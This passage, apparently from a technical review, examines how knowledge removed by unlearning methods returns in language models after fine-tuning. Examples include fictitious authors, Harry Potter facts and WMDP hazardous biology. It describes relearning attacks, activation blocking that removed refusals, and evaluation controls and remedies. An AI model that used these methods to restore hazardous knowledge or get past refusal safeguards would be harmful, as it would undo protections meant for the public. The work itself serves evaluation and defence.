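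More fine-tuning did not always recover more of the unlearned information. When asked for another book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, author of *Promise by the Seine*, one unlearned model gave a nonsensical title after 15 relearning steps and the correct *Le Petit Sultan* after 30. After 48 steps, it gave *Promise by the River Algiers*, apparently because it had begun to copy the title in its fine-tuning data. Testing only the final model would have missed the recovery.

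Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Phi-1.5 that had not been trained on TOFU on the same relearning data, and it never produced a missing title. A model trained on TOFU and then unlearned for 30 steps produced the missing titles in 40% of cases after 30 relearning steps and in 20% after 60. The relearning data could not have taught the titles, so they must have survived in the weights. Unlearning therefore doesn't always remove fine-tuned facts, despite the birthday result.

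In the Harry Potter experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the novels and related discussions, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make the model unlearn them. For relearning, they trained the model on text from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". They tested it with ten questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 relearning steps it gave the right name, but after 1,600 it answered "Dolores Umbridge". The success rate again passed 70% after light unlearning.

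All ten questions have the same answer, so a model that recovered this one name and gave it every time would get full marks. The test gives good evidence that the name survived but little about how much else did. Testing ten different characters, each excluded from the relearning text in turn, would show more.

In another test, Hu and colleagues made a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and then unlearned it. They fine-tuned the model on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4, and asked it to complete 15 passages. The completions became much closer to the original wording, especially when the excerpt had been unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. One completion began with Hermione's name and continued with the rest of Rowling's sentence, although only the name appeared in the relearning text. The same fine-tuning did not help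 an ordinary Llama 2 model, whose average ROUGE-L score was 0.145 before and 0.141 afterwards.

Keyword exclusion works well when the answer is a name, a title or exact wording, because few other words can reveal it. It works less well when the answer is a mechanism or a procedure, which a text can explain without using the expected term. For these answers, the evaluator should check whether the relearning text implies the answer, as in the audit of retain data.

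### Running the same fine-tuning on control models

Two control models supply the values of o and c:

- **The original model, fine-tuned on T.** Its score on V is the most that the unlearned model could be expected to recover. Fine-tuning can raise this score by teaching the question format, or lower it by damaging knowledge, so the original model's score before fine-tuning is not an adequate substitute.
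- **A retain-only model, fine-tuned on T.** It has never learned T or V, so any improvement on V comes from what T teaches, including patterns in the questions.

The following invented scores on V show how to read the results. In every row, the original model scored 80% before fine-tuning on T.

| Original after T | Retain-only after T | Unlearned after T | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 75% | The unlearned model still stores most of V |
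| 80% | 26% | 28% | The test found almost no surviving knowledge |
| 80% | 60% | 62% | T teaches much of V, so the split has failed |
| 45% | 26% | 30% | The fine-tuning destroys knowledge, so the tester should use a gentler setting |

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the failed split. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly, although the model had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

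Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious patterns shared by people who should have nothing in common. But the set has ten questions for each author, so unless the researchers split it by author, some of the improvement could also come from other questions about the same person. Either way, an unlearned model would have improved too, and a tester without a control would have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

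Researchers have begun to include a retain-only model in their relearning tests. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearn 10% of a dataset and then train again on a tenth of what they unlearned. The test measures how long a prefix of an answer must be before the model can complete the rest. The retain-only model required long prefixes throughout, and one version of NPO stayed close to it. *UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators. On a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more of the forgotten class than a retrained model did. Each result came from a single run with 128 generated images.

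A retain-only model is an imperfect reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the model's retain data may contain information correlated with the forget set, and that a different training recipe could produce a different but equally valid model. Training several retain-only models with different random seeds would show how much c varies.

If training a retain-only model takes too much compute, one alternative is a model whose training data predate the facts, as Phi-1.5's training data predate TOFU. Another is a smaller model that scores at chance on both T and V. If the model's score on V rises after fine-tuning on T, the split leaks. A flat score is weaker evidence that the split does not leak, because a larger model may learn patterns that the smaller one does not.

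### What the test can miss

RTT assumes that exposing one hidden fact helps to expose the others. Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) introduces a method that deliberately hides groups of facts separately. The method divides the forget set into groups A, B and C. It trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three.

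They applied this to WMDP, using Zephyr-7B and RMU. When they then fine-tuned the model on questions from C, its accuracy on A was 26%, about chance, compared with 43% after ordinary RMU. A tester who used C as T and A as V would conclude that the knowledge in A was gone. But fine-tuning on text about C, rather than questions from it, raised accuracy on A to 36%. Fine-tuning on questions from A raised accuracy to 40% on B and 50% on C. Some of these increases may come from overlapping questions, since they divided WMDP at random.

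An evaluator can guard against this by rotating the groups, so that each serves as V with several different choices of T, and by fine-tuning on both questions and ordinary text. Format matters for other methods too. Feng and colleagues found that a model tended to relearn from fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data.

Splitting the facts into distant groups makes fine-tuning on one group less likely to teach the answers to another, but also makes the unlearning method more likely to have hidden the groups separately. Singh and colleagues tested JensUn by fine-tuning on two of the five topics in their historical dataset and scoring the other three. This recovered 5% of the facts after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, fine-tuning on up to 10 of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials recovered at most one of the others. These low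 figures may mean that JensUn removes facts, or that fine-tuning on some of them doesn't expose the rest. Testing splits both within and across topics helps distinguish these explanations, provided a control model shows that neither split leaks.

Skills are harder to test because they don't divide into independent facts. Programming tasks share syntax and many techniques, so fine-tuning on some tasks improves performance on others, even in a model that never had the skill. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover skills. An evaluator with a retain-only model could instead compare how quickly it and the unlearned model learn the skill. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it has probably kept part of the skill. Without a retain-only model, the evaluator has no clear way to distinguish recovering a skill from learning it.

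## Judging reports that unrelated fine-tuning restores hazardous knowledge

The relearning tests described so far fine-tune the model on part of the forget set or on text about the same subject. Some researchers have instead fine-tuned unlearned models on data with little or no connection to the removed knowledge, and scores on WMDP's hazardous questions still rose. This suggests the knowledge was still in the weights, but scores can also rise because fine-tuning repaired a damaged model or made it better at choosing among four options.

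### Results from 2024

Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning data that were harmless but related to the test questions. They took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had GPT write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. After fine-tuning unlearned models on these paragraphs, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. A version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO averaged 1.0 before the fine-tuning and 5.1 after it. The original model averaged 5.9.

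The score reflects how relevant and useful a reply seems, so a model that goes from gibberish to fluent but wrong answers would also score higher.

In a separate experiment with lists of names, the same team found that fine-tuning on closely related text restored unlearned content much more often than fine-tuning on less related text. They made a model unlearn a pair of names, then fine-tuned it on text containing only the first name. The model produced the pair in every test. Fine-tuning on English women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, and fine-tuning on gibberish did so 9% of the time.

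Łucki and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) took models unlearned with RMU or LLMU and fine-tuned them on Openwebtext, a general collection of web pages. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's output on retain text close to the original model's. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in percent.

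| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, answered questions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

All four models returned to within two points of their original scores. However, the scores after unlearning were far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often gave no usable answer, which counted as wrong. When Zephyr did answer after LLMU, it was right 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the original model. It answered only about a quarter of the questions, and these may have been easier than the rest. Still, fine-tuning may have done little more than get this model to answer again. After RMU, the models did much worse even on the questions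 they answered, so a return to answering can't explain their recovery.

LLMU also damaged the models more. On Openwebtext, Zephyr's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 after LLMU, but only to 8.5 after RMU. Fine-tuning on Openwebtext should repair some of LLMU's damage, so the RMU results are stronger evidence that knowledge survived, although a general collection of web pages will include some biology.

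### Six unlearned models and school mathematics

A small project published on an internet forum in August 2026 used data much further from biology. Its author took six existing checkpoints (saved versions) of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each trained with a different method to unlearn WMDP's biology material, and fine-tuned them on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The methods included RMU, NPO and GradDiff. IDK-AP trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the material to be forgotten and to answer other questions as before. ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU add a training term intended to make the unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

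The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The third column shows how much of the gap between the unlearned and original scores the fine-tuning closed.

| Method | WMDP biology, before → after | Gap closed | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
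| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

The RMU result is the clearest. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model's biology score rose by 41.4 points, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.3. School mathematics doesn't teach virology, and a general improvement can't explain the gain, so much of the biology was probably still in the weights.

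GradDiff's result is harder to interpret because its MMLU score before fine-tuning was no better than guessing, so the model had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Fine-tuning then raised MMLU by 29.8 points and the biology score by 27.7, but it may simply have repaired a damaged model. This doesn't make the checkpoint safe, because any hazardous knowledge it has after the repair was there beforehand. But the unlearning was not selective, so the recovery is poor evidence about how GradDiff performs when it leaves the rest of the model intact.

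The project can't establish which method resists fine-tuning best, because it tested one checkpoint per method and the RMU checkpoint came from a different developer than the other five. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on the same base model, and its conclusion conflicts with the project's results. It found that methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU, were more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, while methods such as NPO were more resistant to relearning from forget data. Differences in how the developers trained each checkpoint could explain the disagreement.

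GSM-8K may also have been an unusually easy test for the two ILU checkpoints. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses GSM-8K by default when training a model to withstand later fine-tuning. If the developers of these checkpoints followed that default, fine-tuning on other data might restore more of the hazardous knowledge. The paper's experiments used six fine-tuning tasks, including news classification, and averaged the forgetting score over three points during fine-tuning.

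Finally, the author used the original Llama as a control and fine-tuned it in the same way, but the write-up gives only its score before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on mathematics lowered that score to 70%, for example, the RMU checkpoint would have recovered nearly everything the original model still knew.

### What a model scores without the knowledge

Measuring the gap from the unlearned score assumes that a model without the knowledge would score that low. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

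One reason is that the options in many of the questions contain clues to the correct answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, and all three picked the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. On the other 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models about 34%.

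A damaged model may be unable to use these clues. If fine-tuning restores that ability, its score could rise from 27% to about 40% without any recovery of hazardous knowledge. The correction for guessing used in relearning tests can take this into account. With 40% as the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, and 73.2% as the original score, corrected recovery for the six checkpoints is:

| Method | Gap closed | Corrected recovery |
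|---|---|---|
| RMU | 92% | 89% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 54% |
| GradDiff | 59% | 42% |
| NPO | 48% | 28% |
| NPO-ILU | 37% | 13% |
| IDK-AP | 14% | 1% |

The 40% figure comes from different models, so the corrected values are only illustrative. A version of Llama 3 without the knowledge might be better at guessing from the options, which would lower the corrected values further. But the filtered models may have learned some hazardous biology from text that the filter missed, in which case 40% is too high. The RMU result holds for any plausible value of that figure, but the small gains for NPO-ILU and IDK-AP may not reflect any recovered knowledge.

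### Correct answers with and without correct reasoning

The forum project scored the models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the four answer choices. A model can do well on this measure without being able to write a sensible sentence. Both NPO checkpoints produced incoherent text when asked to write, even though the plain NPO checkpoint's biology score had risen by 22.5 points.

The author therefore read what some of the models wrote, and counted a case as "genuine recovery" if the model now answered correctly and its reasoning supported the answer. The main sample came from a different intervention, which blocked one component of the model's activations without fine-tuning. That intervention had raised the RMU checkpoint's score to 53.9% and the ILU-RMU checkpoint's to 57.9%.

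| Answers examined | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, became correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, became correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers had reasoning that supported them. But the same was true of only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct throughout, so a lack of supporting reasoning doesn't show that the rest of the recovery was spurious. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of its answers, so much of the poor reasoning seems to come from damage done by the unlearning.

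For RMU, 23% of the newly correct answers came with text that didn't support them, compared with none of the answers that were correct throughout. This is a clearer sign of a multiple-choice artefact. ILU-RMU shows no such difference. The percentages are all consistent with samples of 30 answers, in which case a figure of 40% would have a standard error of about 9 points.

A smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning gave similar results. The person judging those answers knew which condition they came from, and this could have influenced the judgments. The check suggests that some of RMU's recovery after fine-tuning was genuine, but can't establish how much.

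Other experiments also suggest that multiple-choice scores recover more easily than written answers. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences correctly. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they used an optimised prompt instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy returned almost to its original level when they scored the most probable answer letter, but improved little when they scored the text of the answers.

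O'Brien and colleagues offer a test that falls between the two. They leave the options out of the prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to each full answer. This prevents the model from comparing the options, but 197 of the questions make no sense without them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the ordinary biology questions and 46.3% on this version.

Fine-tuning could also raise a score by stopping the model from refusing. Doshi and Cooper Stickland suspected that unlearning acts as a filter that makes the model refuse harmful questions. The forum project tested this on ILU-RMU. Blocking the activations responsible for refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but left the model's biology score essentially unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded gains above 1.4 points. A loss of refusals is therefore unlikely to explain the 23.8-point rise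 after fine-tuning, at least for this checkpoint.

### Models whose scores did not fully return

Unrelated fine-tuning doesn't always restore the original score. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took models unlearned with several versions of RMU and NPO, among other methods, and fine-tuned them on Wikitext. The models' scores on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions stayed well below their original levels. Scores generally recovered more when unlearning included the study's proposed technique, which adds random noise to the activations on retain text.

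This partial recovery after fine-tuning on Wikitext is weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed. Wikitext was also the retain data, so the unlearning had already trained the models to behave normally on it, and more training on the same text may not disturb what the unlearning changed. When Dang and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the cybersecurity forget documents, the biology scores recovered too, and fine-tuning on the biology documents restored the cybersecurity scores. Documents about hacking are unlikely to have taught the models biology, so at least some of the biology knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

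The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* make a better comparison because they had little hazardous knowledge to recover. Fine-tuning on Wikitext left their biology scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes a model's activations on forget text away from their original direction. We would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out and circuit breaking had only suppressed it. O'Brien and colleagues did not test RMU or NPO in this comparison.

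The filtered models also learned little from long fine-tuning on directly relevant text, WMDP's biology forget documents. An unlearned model is therefore unlikely to learn the answers from a small amount of unrelated text.

Practice with multiple-choice questions had little effect either. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained hazardous terms. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions without obvious clues. But both could already handle the format, so a model that had lost that ability might gain more.

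These models give evaluators something close to the retain-only model that WMDP previously lacked. An evaluator could unlearn the biology from the unfiltered model, fine-tune it and a filtered model on the same unrelated data, and compare their scores. The comparison would be fairly coarse, because the filtered and unfiltered models differ by only about nine points on the questions without obvious clues. The filters also removed some harmless biology, which may account for part of that difference.

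### Questions to ask about a reported recovery

These questions test whether a rise in score shows that knowledge survived unlearning. A poor answer weakens the claim that it survived but does not show that it is gone.

1. **Were the data unrelated in both content and form?** Check whether the fine-tuning data state or imply any answers, and whether the unlearning method had already trained on them. Data on another subject may still share a sentence pattern or question format with the forget set, which could contribute to the recovery. A result that holds for both mathematics problems and ordinary prose is more convincing than one from a single dataset.

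2. **Did general ability change?** Look for scores before and after fine-tuning on a broad exam such as MMLU, and on nearby subjects that the model should have kept, such as school biology. If these rise as much as the hazardous score, the fine-tuning may have repaired general damage. If they stay level or fall, that explanation is much less likely.

3. **Did the researchers give a model without the knowledge the same fine-tuning?** As in any relearning test, the original model needs the same treatment too. If no suitable model exists, the researchers should at least report the results separately for questions that models can't answer from the options alone.

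4. **Did free-text answers improve?** The researchers should ask the questions without options and compare the replies with known correct answers, using a judge who doesn't know which model wrote each reply. The judge should also assess replies from the original model and from the unlearned model before fine-tuning. Correctness and coherence need separate scores, since a model can regain fluent writing without regaining the facts.

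## Explaining why unrelated data brings knowledge back, and what reduces it

If fine-tuning on school mathematics can restore answers about hazardous biology, something inside the model must connect the two. Researchers first looked for the connection in the topic of the fine-tuning data, then in its wording and in how little unlearning had changed the weights. Evaluators need to know which of these matters so they can choose data that make a relearning test demanding.

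### Does a closer topic restore more?

BLUR, the benchmark that combines forget and retain questions, also includes relearning text at three levels of relevance to the removed knowledge. For Harry Potter, the three sets were passages about Harry, general text about wizards and magic, and 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. For WMDP, the two more relevant sets were background on the topics of 15 test questions and general college biology. For RWKU, they were text about films and celebrities and text about car brands. Hu, Kale and colleagues left out TOFU because its facts are invented, which makes degrees of relevance hard to define.

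They then used ROUGE-L recall to compare the new answers with the original model's. These are the scores for models unlearned with NPO:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Close topic | Looser topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| RWKU | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded that training on text closer in topic to the unlearned material restores more of the lost knowledge. The Harry Potter and WMDP scores fit that conclusion, but on RWKU, text about car brands restored about as much as text about celebrities. Filler text lowered the RWKU score for all three unlearning methods they tested.

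Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The sets differ in size, so one pass through a larger set gives the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement can miss the peak. On WMDP, recovery from the loosely related topic had overtaken recovery from the closely related one after two steps.

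They repeated the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO, giving every set for a benchmark the same number of steps and reporting the best score reached during those steps. Most of the close topic's advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter, filler did about as well as passages about Harry.

Those passages contain Harry's date of birth, which one of the test questions asks for. This overlap should have favoured the close topic, so it can't explain why the advantage disappeared. But ROUGE-L measures shared wording rather than correctness, so the filler may not have brought back any facts.

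### Same authors or same question form

Yoon and colleagues propose that similar wording matters more than a shared topic. They measure the similarity of two strings of text as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here |s| is the number of characters in a string, and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For example, "Who is Abilov?" and "Who is Grimkov?" ask about two of TOFU's invented authors. Turning "Abilov" into "Grimkov" takes three substitutions and one insertion. The longer question has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73.

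To compare topic with wording, Yoon and colleagues unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the full name. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the exact name. There were two relearning sets:

- **Same authors, other questions.** One example asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.2349.
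- **Other authors, same question form.** One example asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei on a given date. The average similarity was 0.4513.

Fine-tuning on questions in the same form restored more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions restored nothing, while the same-form questions brought names back within a few updates. The order was the same under NPO. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but fine-tuning on same-form questions restored them completely. Phi-1.5 also recovered names after this kind of fine-tuning.

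A retain-only model fine-tuned in the same way on either set never produced a missing name. This control is important because the first set contains the names. One answer states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is part of the tested fact in reverse. Training on this answer did not teach the retain-only model to name him, and it did not reliably restore the name in the unlearned models.

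The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of the kind of fact requested. Questions in the same form also train the model to go from a birthplace and date to a name, which might restore the names even if the wording were different. The test also covers only ten authors.

Edit distance is a crude measure of form. "Abilov is who?" means the same as "Who is Abilov?", but turning one into the other takes ten edits, so their similarity is only 0.29. The measure also penalises differences in length, so a 40-character question and a 400-character paragraph can't score above 0.10, however closely their sentences match. Yoon and colleagues discuss two alternatives, based on shared templates or grammatical structure.

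Low scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In BLUR, Lorem Ipsum scores between 0.18 and 0.19 against the English test questions, so the 0.2349 for questions about the same authors is not far above the score for nonsense. On WMDP, the close topic, looser topic and filler score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18. Topic and wording both become less similar to the test questions across these sets, so their effects can't be separated. On Harry Potter, the three scores are almost equal, which fits the nearly equal recovery, but this is only one case.

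### How training on one example changes another

A gradient shows how to adjust every weight to change the loss. If fine-tuning data have loss L(R) and the removed answers have loss L(T), one small training step on the data changes L(T) by approximately

ΔL(T) ≈ −η ∇L(T) · ∇L(R)

where η is the learning rate and ∇ denotes a gradient. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the step makes the removed answers more likely, although the data don't contain them. Yoon and colleagues measured this alignment in the unlearned models. For all three methods, questions in the same form had gradients and internal activations much closer to those of the test questions than questions about the same authors did.

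They explain the alignment by saying that unlearning mainly suppresses a shared template. TOFU's answers often begin with words such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues divided the average loss on the template words by the average loss on the names. This ratio rose during unlearning, which means the model lost the template faster than it lost the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restores the template, and the model can then produce the names again. Suppressing one template could therefore hide many facts, and restoring it could expose them together, as Deeb and Roger's test assumes.

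*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a more general theory. It uses a kernel, a set of numbers built from products of gradients, each measuring how strongly training on one piece of text changes the model's output on another.

To apply the theory to unlearning, let S be the probability that the model's answer does not express the removed knowledge. Unlearning raises S, and relearning lowers it. For a one-word answer, a small step of fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

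S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

The drive comes from the new data. It lowers S if the data couple more strongly to answers that express the knowledge than to answers that don't. The rebound comes from the model's own tendency to move back. In the simplest case, where each word couples only to itself,

rebound = −S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbⱼ²

where the aᵢ are the probabilities of the different answers among those without the knowledge, and the bⱼ are the same for answers with it. Suppose S is 0.9 and only one word expresses the knowledge, so Σbⱼ² is 1. If the model always hides the knowledge with the same refusal, Σaᵢ² is also 1 and the rebound is −0.8. If it spreads its other answers evenly over ten words, Σaᵢ² is 0.1 and the rebound is +0.01. The theory therefore predicts that a uniform refusal is easier to reverse.

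Huang and colleagues tested the theory on safety training, training that makes models misbehave, and the sentiment of generated text, but not on unlearning. They state that the theory doesn't cover RMU or knowledge from a model's original training. It therefore can't explain why models unlearned with RMU recovered on WMDP.

The coupling is easier to see in a knowledge-graph embedding, a model that stores a list of numbers for each entity and each relation and scores a fact using the lists for its two entities and its relation. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) removed facts from such models, then continued training the models on other true facts, and the removed facts came back. Removing the fact that Abilov was born in Astana changes the numbers for Abilov and Astana, which damages other facts about them. Later training repairs those facts by moving the numbers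 back toward their old values, and the removed fact returns too.

In these models, shared entities accounted for most of the recovery, and shared relations contributed little. This is nearly the reverse of the TOFU result, where sharing authors mattered less than sharing the question form. The results are compatible if recovery depends on whether new training reverses the weight changes that unlearning made. Topic and form would then both roughly predict which weights the new data will change.

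### Recovery in simpler networks

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network receives a list of true-or-false inputs. Several groups of these inputs are called clauses, and the network detects whether every input in at least one clause is true. The researchers erased one clause and fine-tuned the network on examples of the others. They counted the clause as recovered if the network again detected at least 80% of its examples within 60 steps.

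| Erasure method | Recovered, clauses with separate inputs | Recovered, clauses with shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the network's weights. Distillation trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on the other clauses, so the new network had little or nothing to recover. It works much like a retain-only control, and its low scores suggest that networks did not learn the erased clause from the fine-tuning data. Sharing inputs made recovery more common, as we would expect if recovery happens through overlapping weights.

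Kodama and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning had changed the weights at random or moved them back along the path of the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they calculated how much of the weight change lay along that path. After task-vector erasure and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, the average share was between 0.96 and 1.00. Random changes to four to eight weights would give an average of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so random drift is a poor explanation. But the inputs within a clause are interchangeable, so any training that affects them all equally could also give a share near 1. The share is also the same whether the weights move backwards or forwards along the path, so the evidence that the change undid the erasure is the return of the erased clause.

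Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) ran a similar test on image classifiers. They unlearned 500 unusual images of aeroplanes from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Ordinary aeroplanes would have been uninformative because a network can recognise them without having seen those particular images. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the unusual images to around 50%, close to that of a network retrained without them. Fine-tuning the unlearned networks on only the retain images then raised their accuracy on the unusual images to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

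The retain images included other aeroplanes, so they were related to the forget set, though they didn't overlap with it. But the retrained network was fine-tuned in the same way, so the other aeroplanes can't explain the difference. The result also held when Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual images from every class.

Recovery was somewhat weaker with images the network had never trained on than with the retain images. A relearning test should therefore include some of the original retain data where available. However, the partial recovery on WMDP after fine-tuning on Wikitext suggests that retain data won't always be the harder test.

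The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning fairly well. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to the weights, or directly rewarding distance from the original weights, while training on the retain set. Both reduced recovery considerably, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Distance alone can't show that knowledge was removed, since a developer can move weights a long way without changing the ones that store a fact.

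Fazel and colleagues instead predict how later training will move the weights and choose an edit that should survive it. They measure leakage as how much further the removed facts rise in the ranking than they do in a retrained model given the same training. Their method cut leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest existing method for knowledge graphs. It relies on each fact involving only three short lists of numbers, so it doesn't transfer easily to a language model.

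### Varying the questions before unlearning

If unlearning suppresses a template, a developer can vary the syntax of the forget questions so that they don't all share one. Yoon and colleagues call this syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU name questions in different forms and kept the versions least like the originals. The average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form relearning set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

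After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, none of the names returned during relearning. The ratio of template loss to name loss approached 1, so unlearning had suppressed the names about as strongly as the words around them. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which reduced the damage to its other knowledge. The average of three performance measures rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on the retained authors and from 0.40 to 0.49 on real authors, but hardly changed on general facts. The model still lost much of its knowledge of the retained authors.

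The test of this remedy was fairly easy because the relearning data kept the original question form, which the varied forget set no longer used. A harder test would fine-tune the model on questions about other authors, written in each of the new forms. TOFU's facts may also be easier to remove than knowledge the model learned earlier.

Diversification also uses up wordings that an evaluator might have kept for testing, which makes questions that take another route more important.

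### JensUn++ and later unlearning

JensUn++ also uses varied questions, but about facts from the model's original training. Peleg and colleagues train the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information," and to match the original model's output on retain questions. They pair each forget question with a retain question in the same format so that the model can't rely on format to decide when to refuse.

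Half the time, the model is trained to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it is given part of the original answer and trained to switch to the refusal from there. This makes one correct word less likely to bring out the rest of the answer. Without the partial answers, the model's training loss was almost zero, but it still revealed 48% of the facts about the Challenger disaster, compared with none under the full method.

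In the experiment that removed SUITE's four topics one after another, the final JensUn++ model revealed none of the 75 facts about the first three topics and 12% of those about the fourth, Britney Spears's conservatorship. Peleg and colleagues take this as a sign that no benign relearning occurred.

Unlearning another topic later is a weak test of that claim, because it trains the model to give the same refusal to similar questions. If data with a familiar form can undo suppression, data that pair the same form with a refusal should strengthen it. An ordinary user's fine-tuning data would instead contain real answers.

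In another, harder test, the researchers unlearned all four topics together, then fine-tuned the models on the retain questions used in the unlearning, with their correct answers. Some of these questions have the same sentence form as forget questions. The table shows the percentage of removed facts that each model revealed afterwards.

| Model | JensUn++ | JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 18% |
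| Ministral 3 3B | 23% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12% | 20% |

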